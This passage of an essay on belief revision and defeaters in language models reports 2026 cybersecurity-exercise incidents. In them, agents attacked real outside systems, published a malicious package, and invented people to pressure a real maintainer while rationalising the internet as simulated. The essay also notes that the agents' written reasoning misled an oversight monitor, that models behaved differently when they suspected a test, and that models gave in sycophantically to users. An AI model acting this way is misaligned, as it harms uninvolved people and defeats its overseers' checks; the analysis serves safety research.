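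Small errors of this kind matter more as arguments become longer. When asked which claims stood, Qwen3.5-27B fully solved 72.5% of the problems at the five simplest levels but only 10% at the five most complex. Its partial-credit score fell only from 95 to 85. A model like this gets most of an argument right, but a user who relies on a single claim may still be misled if the model got that claim wrong.

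Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct answers to newly generated problems. Its success rate rose from 24% to 80% on tasks that require changing the arguments, but only from 16% to 27% on tasks that require analysing them. On a separate test, the model almost never revised its earlier conclusions when new evidence called for it, either before or after the training.

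### Whether undercutting requires self-knowledge

Defeat is in one respect easier to recognize in a printed argument than in one's own reasoning, because the printed argument's premises are on the page. A person who learns of an undercutter, which attacks only one reason for a belief, may have to work out whether her own belief rests on that reason. Scott Sturgeon argued in 2014 that an undercutter defeats her belief only in combination with her beliefs about what that belief is based on. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, counts against the conclusion however she reached it.

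Two variations on the wet street make his view attractive. In the first, the woman believes it rained because she heard last night's forecast, but she mistakenly thinks her belief rests on the wet street. When she hears about the lorry, it would be unreasonable for her to carry on as if nothing had happened, even though the lorry doesn't affect her real reason. In the second, her belief does rest on the wet street, but she sincerely thinks it rests on the forecast, so the lorry seems irrelevant to her.

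In a 2021 reply, Matthew McGrath defended a view closer to Pollock's, on which undercutting doesn't depend on such beliefs. That view looks strongest in the second variation. Her belief is still based on the wet street, which no longer supports it, so the belief has lost its justification whether or not she notices. Her mistake about the forecast may excuse her, but it doesn't restore the justification. Sturgeon's condition also seems too demanding for simpler minds. A dog stops running to the door if its owner jingles the keys and stays at home day after day, yet the dog presumably has no beliefs about what its expectations are based on.

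The first variation is harder for Pollock's side. They could say that the woman's belief about rain is still well supported and that her fault is failing to act on her own view of her reasons. That seems right, but they would then be conceding that false beliefs about one's reasons can make a person irrational in some way.

The dispute matters in practice for models because their accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. Suppose a model bases a diagnosis on the wording of a question but writes that it saw a fracture line in the X-ray. A colleague then points out that whoever wrote the question always uses that wording, whatever the X-ray shows. This undercuts the model's real reason. If the model relies on its own account, it will answer that the diagnosis rests on the fracture line and keep it. The patient is no better off if we say, with Sturgeon, that nothing has yet defeated the diagnosis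 than if we say, with Pollock, that something has and the model fails to respond.

A model can avoid the problem by ignoring its account of why it gave its first answer. In the study by Park and colleagues, the correct procedure is to remove the withdrawn items and work out the answer again from the rest. This is possible when all the relevant evidence is in the conversation. It is much harder when the conclusion comes from something the model learned in training, because the model can't simply delete what it learned and start again.

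Models may not be good at judging when they need to go back to the original evidence, either. Park and colleagues asked them about this after each withdrawal. On both logic tasks, the models made more errors when the answer should have stayed the same, yet they reported less need to go back in those cases. The reports are hard to interpret, because a model might have judged correctly that the withdrawal made no difference and still have answered wrongly.

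### Predictable changes of mind

These tests all require someone to know the right answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't. It uses the fact that a rational reasoner can't predict from her current belief which way new evidence will move it on average.

The wet street example shows why. Before she opens the door, the woman gives rain a probability of 0.20. On 24 mornings in 100, she will find the street wet and raise that probability to 0.67. On the other 76, she will find it dry and lower it to about 0.05. Weighted by how often each happens, the two new probabilities average 0.20, the same as her starting one. If she expected to end up more confident of rain than she is now, she should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

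To look for violations, He and colleagues fit a straight line to a model's beliefs across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. For a rational reasoner it should be close to zero. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further than those which start low. Here is an example with four made-up questions:

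| Prior belief | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

Each 0.20 increase in the prior adds 0.04 to the change, so the score is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. This reasoner becomes more confident in whatever it already leaned towards.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated how strongly it expressed a belief at each stage. With ordinary chains of thought, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score per step of reasoning was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically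 made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no score differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, higher Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, and those near 0.04 had Brier scores slightly above it. The researchers did not establish such a link for the paper reviews, and the opinions had no correct answers to check against.

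A model can get a low score and still have serious faults. One that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero, the same as a perfect reasoner, so a model that repeated "yes" with the same confidence after every defeater in DERELAB would pass. So would a model that became 0.05 more confident of everything it considered, because a shift that is the same for all beliefs doesn't affect the slope. The score also misses curved patterns because it measures only the slope of a straight line. If beliefs of 0.20 and 0.80 always fell by 0.06 and those of 0.40 and 0.60 always rose by 0.06, the changes would be completely predictable, but the score would be zero.

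Good reasoning can also produce a high score. Suppose a model starts out underconfident and gives a probability of 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time. Good reasoning should move those beliefs up and the matching beliefs at 40% down, which would produce a positive score. This is unlikely to explain the forecasting results, because higher scores were linked to worse forecasts, but it could explain the results for opinions.

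### Giving way without a reason

A model can also give up a conclusion too easily. In a pattern familiar to chatbot users, the model gives a correct answer, the user writes "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes it. The user has given no reason to think the answer is false or to distrust the evidence for it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

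A user's objection alone may still carry a little information, because people probably object more often to wrong answers. Suppose users object to 40% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 2 against the answer. If the model was 90% sure, its odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or about 82%. The model should give the same answer with slightly less confidence, and change it only if the user supplies stronger evidence.

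Sadhu and colleagues tested for a similar failure when they included updates about a neighbouring branch of the hierarchy, which have no bearing on the question. In the easier conversations, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of these updates, Llama 3.1 70B after 15%, and GPT-5.1 after fewer than 1%. A model may resist irrelevant facts and still give in to a user's objection, or the reverse, but both failures involve abandoning an answer without a reason to.

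Holding firm does not make a model accurate either. Gemma 4 E4B switched to a wrong answer after only 4% of the irrelevant updates, but it was right on just 45% of those turns because it mostly kept answers that were already wrong. Users need models with defeater-sensitivity, the disposition to revise a conclusion when there is a real reason to and to keep it when a challenge contains none.

A model's response to a challenge carries almost no information unless the model backs down much more often after sound objections than after empty ones. Suppose it backs down after 90% of sound objections and 80% of empty ones. A doctor who questions its diagnosis and sees it back down learns very little about whether her objection was sound, because the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. If the model backed down after only 5% of empty objections, the ratio would be 18. A developer who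 reports only one of these rates can make a model look good even if it rarely backs down or almost always does.

It is hard to make models selective about changing their answers just by instructing them to be. Park and colleagues tried telling models not to change an answer merely because a withdrawal had occurred. Together with a similar instruction, this raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in cases where the answer should stay the same.

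Training on both cases where the answer should stay the same and cases where it should change worked far better. Five models trained this way on tracking people's locations were each right at least 98% of the time on new examples of both kinds. But training on the task of choosing a candidate raised accuracy on the location task by only five or six percentage points. The models may have learned how withdrawals work in one kind of puzzle without learning to check what the remaining evidence supports.

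## Models that took the real internet for a simulation

The tests of withdrawn premises and defeaters were short puzzles with no outside consequences. In 2026, several AI agents held on to false conclusions for hours while acting on real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises that one outside company built. The agents had to break into a practice network and find hidden text. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the agents broke into systems whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

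In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it regretted putting this so strongly, because its only evidence of what the models believed was what they had written. Even if a model did believe this, the belief may have been poorly supported, and the model may have acted for some other reason.

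### How signs of reality joined the story

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. It soon decided to solve the exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software repository, where it expected one of the exercise's fictional users to install it. Publishing it took most of the run. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that open new packages in isolation to check them. The model used access it gained from one of these systems to enter the company's live database.

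Mythos 5 noticed signs that the internet was real. At action 81, it wrote that the repository's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When it found many genuine web domains, it called the simulation "very elaborate". When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

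Any one of these interpretations could be right if the simulation were good enough. But each realistic detail required a better simulation than Mythos 5 had previously assumed, and its reasoning never addressed whether anyone would have built one that good.

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the run on its own, without the preceding context. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled an output as evidence of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether they were real 27% of the time.

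Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which the model admitted they might peaked at about 88% shortly after it committed to its plan. The share then stayed near 60% until about action 170 and fell to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero after about action 870, including when the model published the package. Twice during the run, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the share jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

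### The sealed replica

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, took the question more seriously. It worked on its assigned target until the exercise's software shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens working out whether what it had found was real.

The model found mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. Websites had genuine digital certificates, which prove a site's identity, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back too fast for a real round trip over the network. The model concluded that it was inside a "sealed replica" of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring systems for targets that belonged to other contestants and broke into one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

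In the transcript, the model read 31% of the pieces of evidence as signs of the real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and it took no position on the rest. A separate instance that saw the same pieces one at a time judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model made the same mistake in 75% of the replays, again concluding that the internet was simulated.

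### What the prompt can and cannot explain

The instances that saw the outputs one at a time had not read the prompt. Someone who sees a person in police uniform on a film set is right to assume the person is an actor, even though the same uniform on an ordinary street would suggest a real officer. Likewise, a model that has read that it has no internet access should start out more inclined to think a realistic website is simulated. So some of the gap between 79% and 1% is rational.

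The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic asked the separate instances whether each output looked real, but nobody asked the model during its run. A model that had already settled the question might not comment on every new page. The comparison for the research model is better in this respect because it covers only the period when the model was weighing that question, but the separate instance also lacked the context.

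Other results are harder to explain by the prompt. At action 80, most answers admitted possible real impact. By action 1,400 almost none did, though the prompt was the same. The evidence can't explain the fall either, since most of the outputs looked real. Anyone who could have foreseen the fall should have been as confident of a simulation at the start as at the end, which is the principle behind the Martingale Score. The jump after the second compaction is also hard to explain by evidence, because compaction changes the model's context and nothing about the internet.

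Admissions of possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators would not read, even though whether the operators read an answer has no bearing on whether a website is real.

In some answers, the model admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question was a reason to reconsider the action, but it was not evidence that the target was less likely to be real.

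Newer models also interpreted the same transcripts, including the prompt, differently. When asked just before the key step, Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% of answers on Mythos 5's transcript and 79% on the research model's. Mythos 5 did so in at most 22%. The actions may have been easier for Mythos 5.1 to judge because it had not taken them itself, but its answers show that the prompt did not force models to believe they were in a simulation.

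The research model's own admission of bias is weaker evidence, because a model that readily gives in to criticism would have admitted bias whether or not it was biased. When Anthropic suggested that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, every answer admitted at least some bias, and 28% went on to conclude that the internet was real.

### What a perfect replica costs

A perfect replica of the internet would produce everything that the real internet produces, but under Bayes' rule it also matters how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses: an ordinary sandbox, meaning a small practice network with a few imitation websites; a perfect replica; and the real internet. Based on its prompt and its experience of such exercises, the agent gives the sandbox a probability of 0.949 and the real internet 0.05. It gives the replica only 0.001,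 because hardly anyone could build one.

The agent then makes four observations, such as a genuine certificate or an unexpected outside visitor. Each is a third as likely in the sandbox as in the replica or on the real internet. If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, the sandbox's probability is multiplied by 1/3 four times, or 1/81, relative to the others:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
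|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sandbox | 0.949 | 1/81 | 0.0117 | 19% |
| Perfect replica | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 2% |
| Real internet | 0.050 | 1 | 0.0500 | 80% |

Each posterior is the product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0627. The posteriors add up to 101% because of rounding. An agent that began 95% sure it was in some kind of simulation should now think the internet is four times as likely to be real as simulated.

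The observations make the replica more probable relative to the sandbox, but not relative to the real internet. A hypothesis that can explain everything must start with a lower prior. The replica started a fiftieth as probable as the real internet, and the observations don't change that ratio. After four more observations of the same kind, the sandbox would be at 0.3%, the replica still at 2%, and the real internet at 98%.

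An agent that treats "simulation" as one hypothesis can combine the high prior of an ordinary sandbox with the perfect predictions of a replica. It ignores the replica's lower prior, so its confidence that it is in a simulation stays at 95%. Mythos 5's reasoning looks very much like this. The model began with a reasonable belief in a practice network and ended up believing in a fake internet with its own security industry, but it wrote as if this were the same belief throughout.

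The research model had some evidence that the calculation leaves out. If the missing files and the fast replies were each ten times as likely in a copy as on the real internet, together they would turn odds of 1 to 50 into 2 to 1 in favour of the copy. But a copy that loses files and mistimes its replies is imperfect, so the model can't also assume that the copy would get every certificate right. Both oddities might also have ordinary explanations, such as a deleted store or a reply saved from an earlier request.

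The three hypotheses could also leave out the true explanation. In a later test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 saw a genuine-looking certificate and reasoned that either it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or the simulation held GitHub's secret key. It considered the second impossible and concluded that GitHub was real. In fact, a language model was making up the replies to its commands. Such a set-up is much easier to build than a replica of the internet, so it deserves a higher prior probability. If it were given a prior of 0.02, taken from the sandbox hypothesis, and fitted the four observations as well as the real internet does, the probability of the real internet would end at 61% instead of 80%. An agent can test for such a set-up, though, by running calculations that a language model would struggle to fake.

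### When rejecting awkward evidence helps

Scientists often distrust a result because it clashes with what they already believe, and sometimes they are right to. *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, by Trpin and Justin, begins with two cases. In 2011, an experiment in Italy seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected an error, and the cause was a badly connected cable. But Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly off, and for decades physicists played down better measurements because they disagreed with his.

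To find out when this habit helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents who learn about a small world in which clouds, rain and a sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The agents know which factors influence which, but have to estimate the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds, they see 100 samples of the world. Ordinary agents accept every update to their estimates. Coherence agents work out which complete state of the world the update would make most probable, and reject the update if that state is less coherent than the one they favoured before.

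At the end, the researchers measured how far each agent's probabilities Q were from the true ones P, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible states x, and a perfect set of beliefs scores zero. The table shows how much closer to the truth the coherence agents finished. Negative numbers mean they finished further away.

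| Evidence | Starting beliefs within 0.05 of the truth | Starting beliefs up to 0.40 off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of values flipped at random | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 5% of values flipped at random | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% chance of a biased source | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 5% chance of a biased source | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Random errors pull estimates towards one half. If 30% of values flip, something true on 80% of days will appear true on only 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Ordinary agents learn the wrong figure, while coherence agents reject many of the updates and stay near their good starting beliefs. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit to this conservatism. An agent that ignored all the evidence would also have kept its good starting beliefs, so the filter could produce this benefit without being good at identifying errors.

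With a biased source, the filter could make the agent's beliefs less accurate. In one example, the ordinary agent moved steadily towards the truth while the coherence agent moved away from it, apparently because the filter had accepted misleading evidence and rejected reliable evidence.

Mythos 5 started with a false belief and received mostly reliable evidence, which are the conditions in which the filter does harm. The comparison is loose, because the simulated agents discard evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, whereas Mythos 5 kept it and reinterpreted it. This may be worse than discarding it, which leaves a belief unchanged, because reinterpreted evidence can seem to support the belief. For example, a scanner reclassified as a scripted character looks like another detail the simulation got right. The physicists who distrusted the neutrino result also wanted somebody to look for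 the fault, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real.

### Delusion as an inference

Psychologists have studied people who protect a false belief in a similar way. A patient with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his wife. A common explanation is that brain damage has cut the link between recognising a face and responding to it emotionally, so his wife looks the same to him but he doesn't feel what he usually feels when he sees her.

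Max Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton argued in *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (2010) that the patient uses inference to the best explanation to conclude from this missing response that his wife is an impostor. The lack of response would be expected if the woman were a stranger, but very surprising if she were his wife. On their Bayesian account, adopting the belief can therefore be a reasonable reaction to abnormal data, but it is irrational to keep it after his family and doctors assure him that she is his wife. Other patients lack the emotional response but have no delusion, so Coltheart and his co-authors propose a second impairment, in the ability to evaluate beliefs.

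The psychologist Ryan McKay replied in 2012 that they had been too generous about the first step. Impostors who look exactly like somebody's wife are extremely rare. If the prior odds that the woman is an impostor are 1 to 1,000,000, and the missing response is 1,000 times as likely if she is one, the posterior odds are 1 to 1,000, so the patient should still believe that she is his wife. McKay suggested that patients give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the data and too little to its prior.

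The perfect impostor plays the same role in the patient's reasoning as the perfect replica did in the research model's, and McKay's objection applies to both. Coltheart's two stages fit Mythos 5 better. It had good reason to believe at first that it was in a simulation, because the prompt implied one, but it then failed to revise that belief. It didn't have a general impairment in evaluating evidence, since separate instances of the same model recognised most of the outputs as real. Its judgement failed only in the context of its own earlier actions and conclusions.

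### Whether the false belief drove the action

If the belief in a simulation explains what Mythos 5 did, weakening the belief should change its behaviour. This applies the test for basing to an action. Anthropic used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence. The researchers added signs that the systems were real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the edits. In one run it wrote that the repository looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

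The 88% is hard to interpret, because writing that something may be real can be an empty hedge. The edits changed what the model mentioned more than what it would affirm. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the actions might affect real people or systems, the model said they might in only 17% of answers, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and that difference could be due to chance.

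Stronger interventions did change behaviour. The table also shows the research model, starting from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Went ahead before | Went ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% | About 45% |
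| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live and not a replica | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | A fictitious company name | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Its reasoning opens by stating that the target is real | 86%, with a neutral opening | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
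| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The belief therefore had some effect on Mythos 5's behavior. Once a single line ruled out a simulation, the model gave up its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. It seems to have treated any doubt that the target was real as permission to go ahead.

That is a bad rule whatever the evidence. A hunter who is 95% sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer should not shoot, because it might be a person. In the replica calculation, the agent started with a 5% probability that it was on the real internet, before it had observed anything. At that stage it would have been justified in believing that it was in a sandbox, but not in attacking systems that would belong to strangers if it was wrong. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness and distinguishes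 it from biased reasoning.

Opus 4.7 shows that a model can act recklessly without believing it is in a simulation. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, mostly because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Its behaviour changed when it was given evidence that it lacked permission, but not when it was given evidence that the company was real, so its actions seem to have depended on the false belief about permission.

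Having already started also made the model less likely to stop. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in bounds, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% after the model had taken one more turn and 40% after three, even though it could still read the reminder.

The models also had no good way to give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and during the run it broke into an outside system. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. An agent that can't stop has a strong incentive to find some target it can accept, and believing it is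 in a simulation makes almost any target seem acceptable.

### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI had a similar incident in its own tests, but it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

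Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible within its limits, but the agents also misbehaved in some runs without that error. In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain what the agent had believed. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), which accompanies a full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

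During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", and the summary produced by compaction repeated the word. Compaction can turn a guess into a premise, because the model later reads its own summary as a record of what it has established. The researchers therefore replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. A simulator with no internet access generated the responses to the model's commands.

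As in Anthropic's experiments, evidence changed Mythos 5's answers well before anything changed its actions. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

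Most of the other models tested also sometimes attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 types that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, which it took as a sign of planted bait. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. In 34%, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. This argument is circular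 because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

In about 1% of answers, the model took agreement between separate websites about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation. Such agreement is usually evidence that the sources are right, and inconsistencies would have been better evidence of a fake.

Every invalid reason favoured a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in favour of the conclusion that would let it finish its task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and there were few good reasons to think otherwise. A model that reached the false conclusion, whatever the cause, would have had to support it with bad reasons. A fairer test would include cases where the false conclusion is inconvenient. The researchers' stronger argument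 is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations for signs that it privately doubted its environment was simulated. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated (19%), the paragraph indicated that something was real. A second tool detects activations that resemble those preceding particular words. Activations linked to words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and 8.2% in comparable text.

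This evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the autoencoders can confabulate. In one example, the paragraph described a real payment page loading, but "real" may have meant only that the page was working. Interpreting the 19% would require the same figure from runs in which the internet really was simulated.

The tools also described the model as building a justification for continuing in 4% of the answers that called its actions harmless. But the model was writing out a case for continuing at those points, so the description may reflect what the text said rather than a hidden motive. None of this establishes that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real. At most, it adds a little to the evidence from the model's inconsistent answers.

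The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, based on Opus 4.8, that Anthropic used to check transcripts after the fact for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, however. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, and it flagged nothing in the actions themselves.

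### Newer models

Later Claude models did better in most of these tests. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, which could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to in 32% of runs.

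Replays of the original transcripts gave more mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 always held back on the next turn, Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself did so 23% of the time. But at the point where the research model turned to its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. Some may have had good reason to think so, since an AI-written message can reveal a simulation. But a model that would have reached the same conclusion on the real internet was right only by luck, like the woman who inferred that it had rained from a road that the lorry had wet. Researchers can't easily distinguish these cases in a simulated test, because the conclusion is true in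 both.

Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2% of AISI's runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

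Anthropic searched the training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. It did find that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that a website was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Such training could teach a model to expect simulations and to act as if nothing in them matters, and both lessons would be dangerous on a real network. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5 more training on tasks that included impossible ones, for which the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. This version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

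## What would make a model's inference justified

Mythos 5 encountered signs of the real internet throughout its run and explained them away. The models that described missing X-rays had received no images at all. The reasoning was coherent in both cases, but the two failures need different remedies. The table compares all seven cases by what happened between the evidence and the conclusion.

| Case | Did evidence reach the model? | Did the conclusion depend on it? | Did the model consider rivals? | Did a defeater change the conclusion? | Did the conclusion drive an action? |
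|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | No, only the question | No | Most answers never raised a missing image | Partly: GPT-5.1 did worse once told the image was gone | No action |
| Answers chosen before the reasoning | Yes, in the question | Often not on the written reasons | Not tested | Not tested | No action |
| Repeated answers | Only the question | Repeats added no new evidence | Only as minority answers | Not tested | No action |
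| Rumours from true posts | Yes, but somebody had selected it | Yes | Not measured | Warnings helped, perhaps through general caution | No action |
| Faults in artificial organisms | Yes, usually | Partly | Badly, unless given each rival's predictions | Unclear: contrary results often went unused | Repairs worked with or without the right diagnosis |
| Withdrawn premises and new facts | Yes | Partly | Some models overlooked a candidate | Unevenly: models dropped supported answers and kept defeated ones | No action |
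| The real internet | Yes | Weakly | Yes, then dismissed them | Only blunt statements did | Partly |

When an X-ray is missing, the fault lies in the input, and better reasoning wouldn't help because the model has nothing about the patient to reason from. Someone has to supply the image, or the model has to decline to answer. The models that accepted rumours or misdiagnosed organisms had relevant input but weighed it badly. More input may not fix that, since agents that ran more experiments than usual diagnosed no better. If a stated reason played no part in reaching the conclusion, the explanation is faulty, but the conclusion may still be sound, and correcting the reason wouldn't change the conclusion.

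These faults can occur together. If a model without an X-ray takes its diagnosis from the wording of a question and then cites an invented fracture line, it lacks the evidence it needs and also gives a reason that played no part in the diagnosis. Repeated answers are different because the bad inference is made by whoever counts them. Each answer may be the best the model can do, but the person counting is wrong to treat ten runs as ten independent sources.

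### Four theories of justification

Theories of justification disagree about some of these cases, such as a correct benchmark diagnosis made without the X-ray, a sound argument that a model wrote for an answer it had already chosen, and Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation when it published its malicious package.

Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer's own mind. Internalist coherentists say that a belief is justified by its fit with her other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes several accounts of fit. Consistency alone is too weak, and requiring every belief to entail or follow from every other is too strict. C. I. Lewis required each belief to become more probable given the rest. But a small set of beliefs can easily meet that requirement, and a believer could keep her beliefs coherent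 by leaving out any that don't fit.

A chain of thought is a small set of this kind. The invented description supports the diagnosis, and nothing in the text mentions the missing X-ray, so a coherentist who looks at one conversation has to call the reasoning justified. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has a stricter version, in which coherence justifies an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is roughly true. She points out that *Middlemarch* is highly coherent because George Eliot was a good novelist. The best explanation of a coherent mirage is that the model has learned how X-ray reports are usually written. Somebody who knows there was no X-ray can give that explanation, but a model that mistook its own description for an observation would think the X-ray explained the coherence best.

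Coherentists also approve of the sound argument, since traditional versions of their theory give a belief's causal history no role in justification. They have more grounds to criticize Mythos 5, which had to posit an increasingly improbable simulation to account for its observations. But once it had reclassified each anomaly as part of the simulation, few remained for coherentists to cite.

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how it was formed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur has good reasons that entail a conclusion, but he believes it out of wishful thinking, so his belief isn't justified. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. If the process is an inference, it should yield mostly true conclusions when the premises are true,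 and the believer must be justified in believing the premises.

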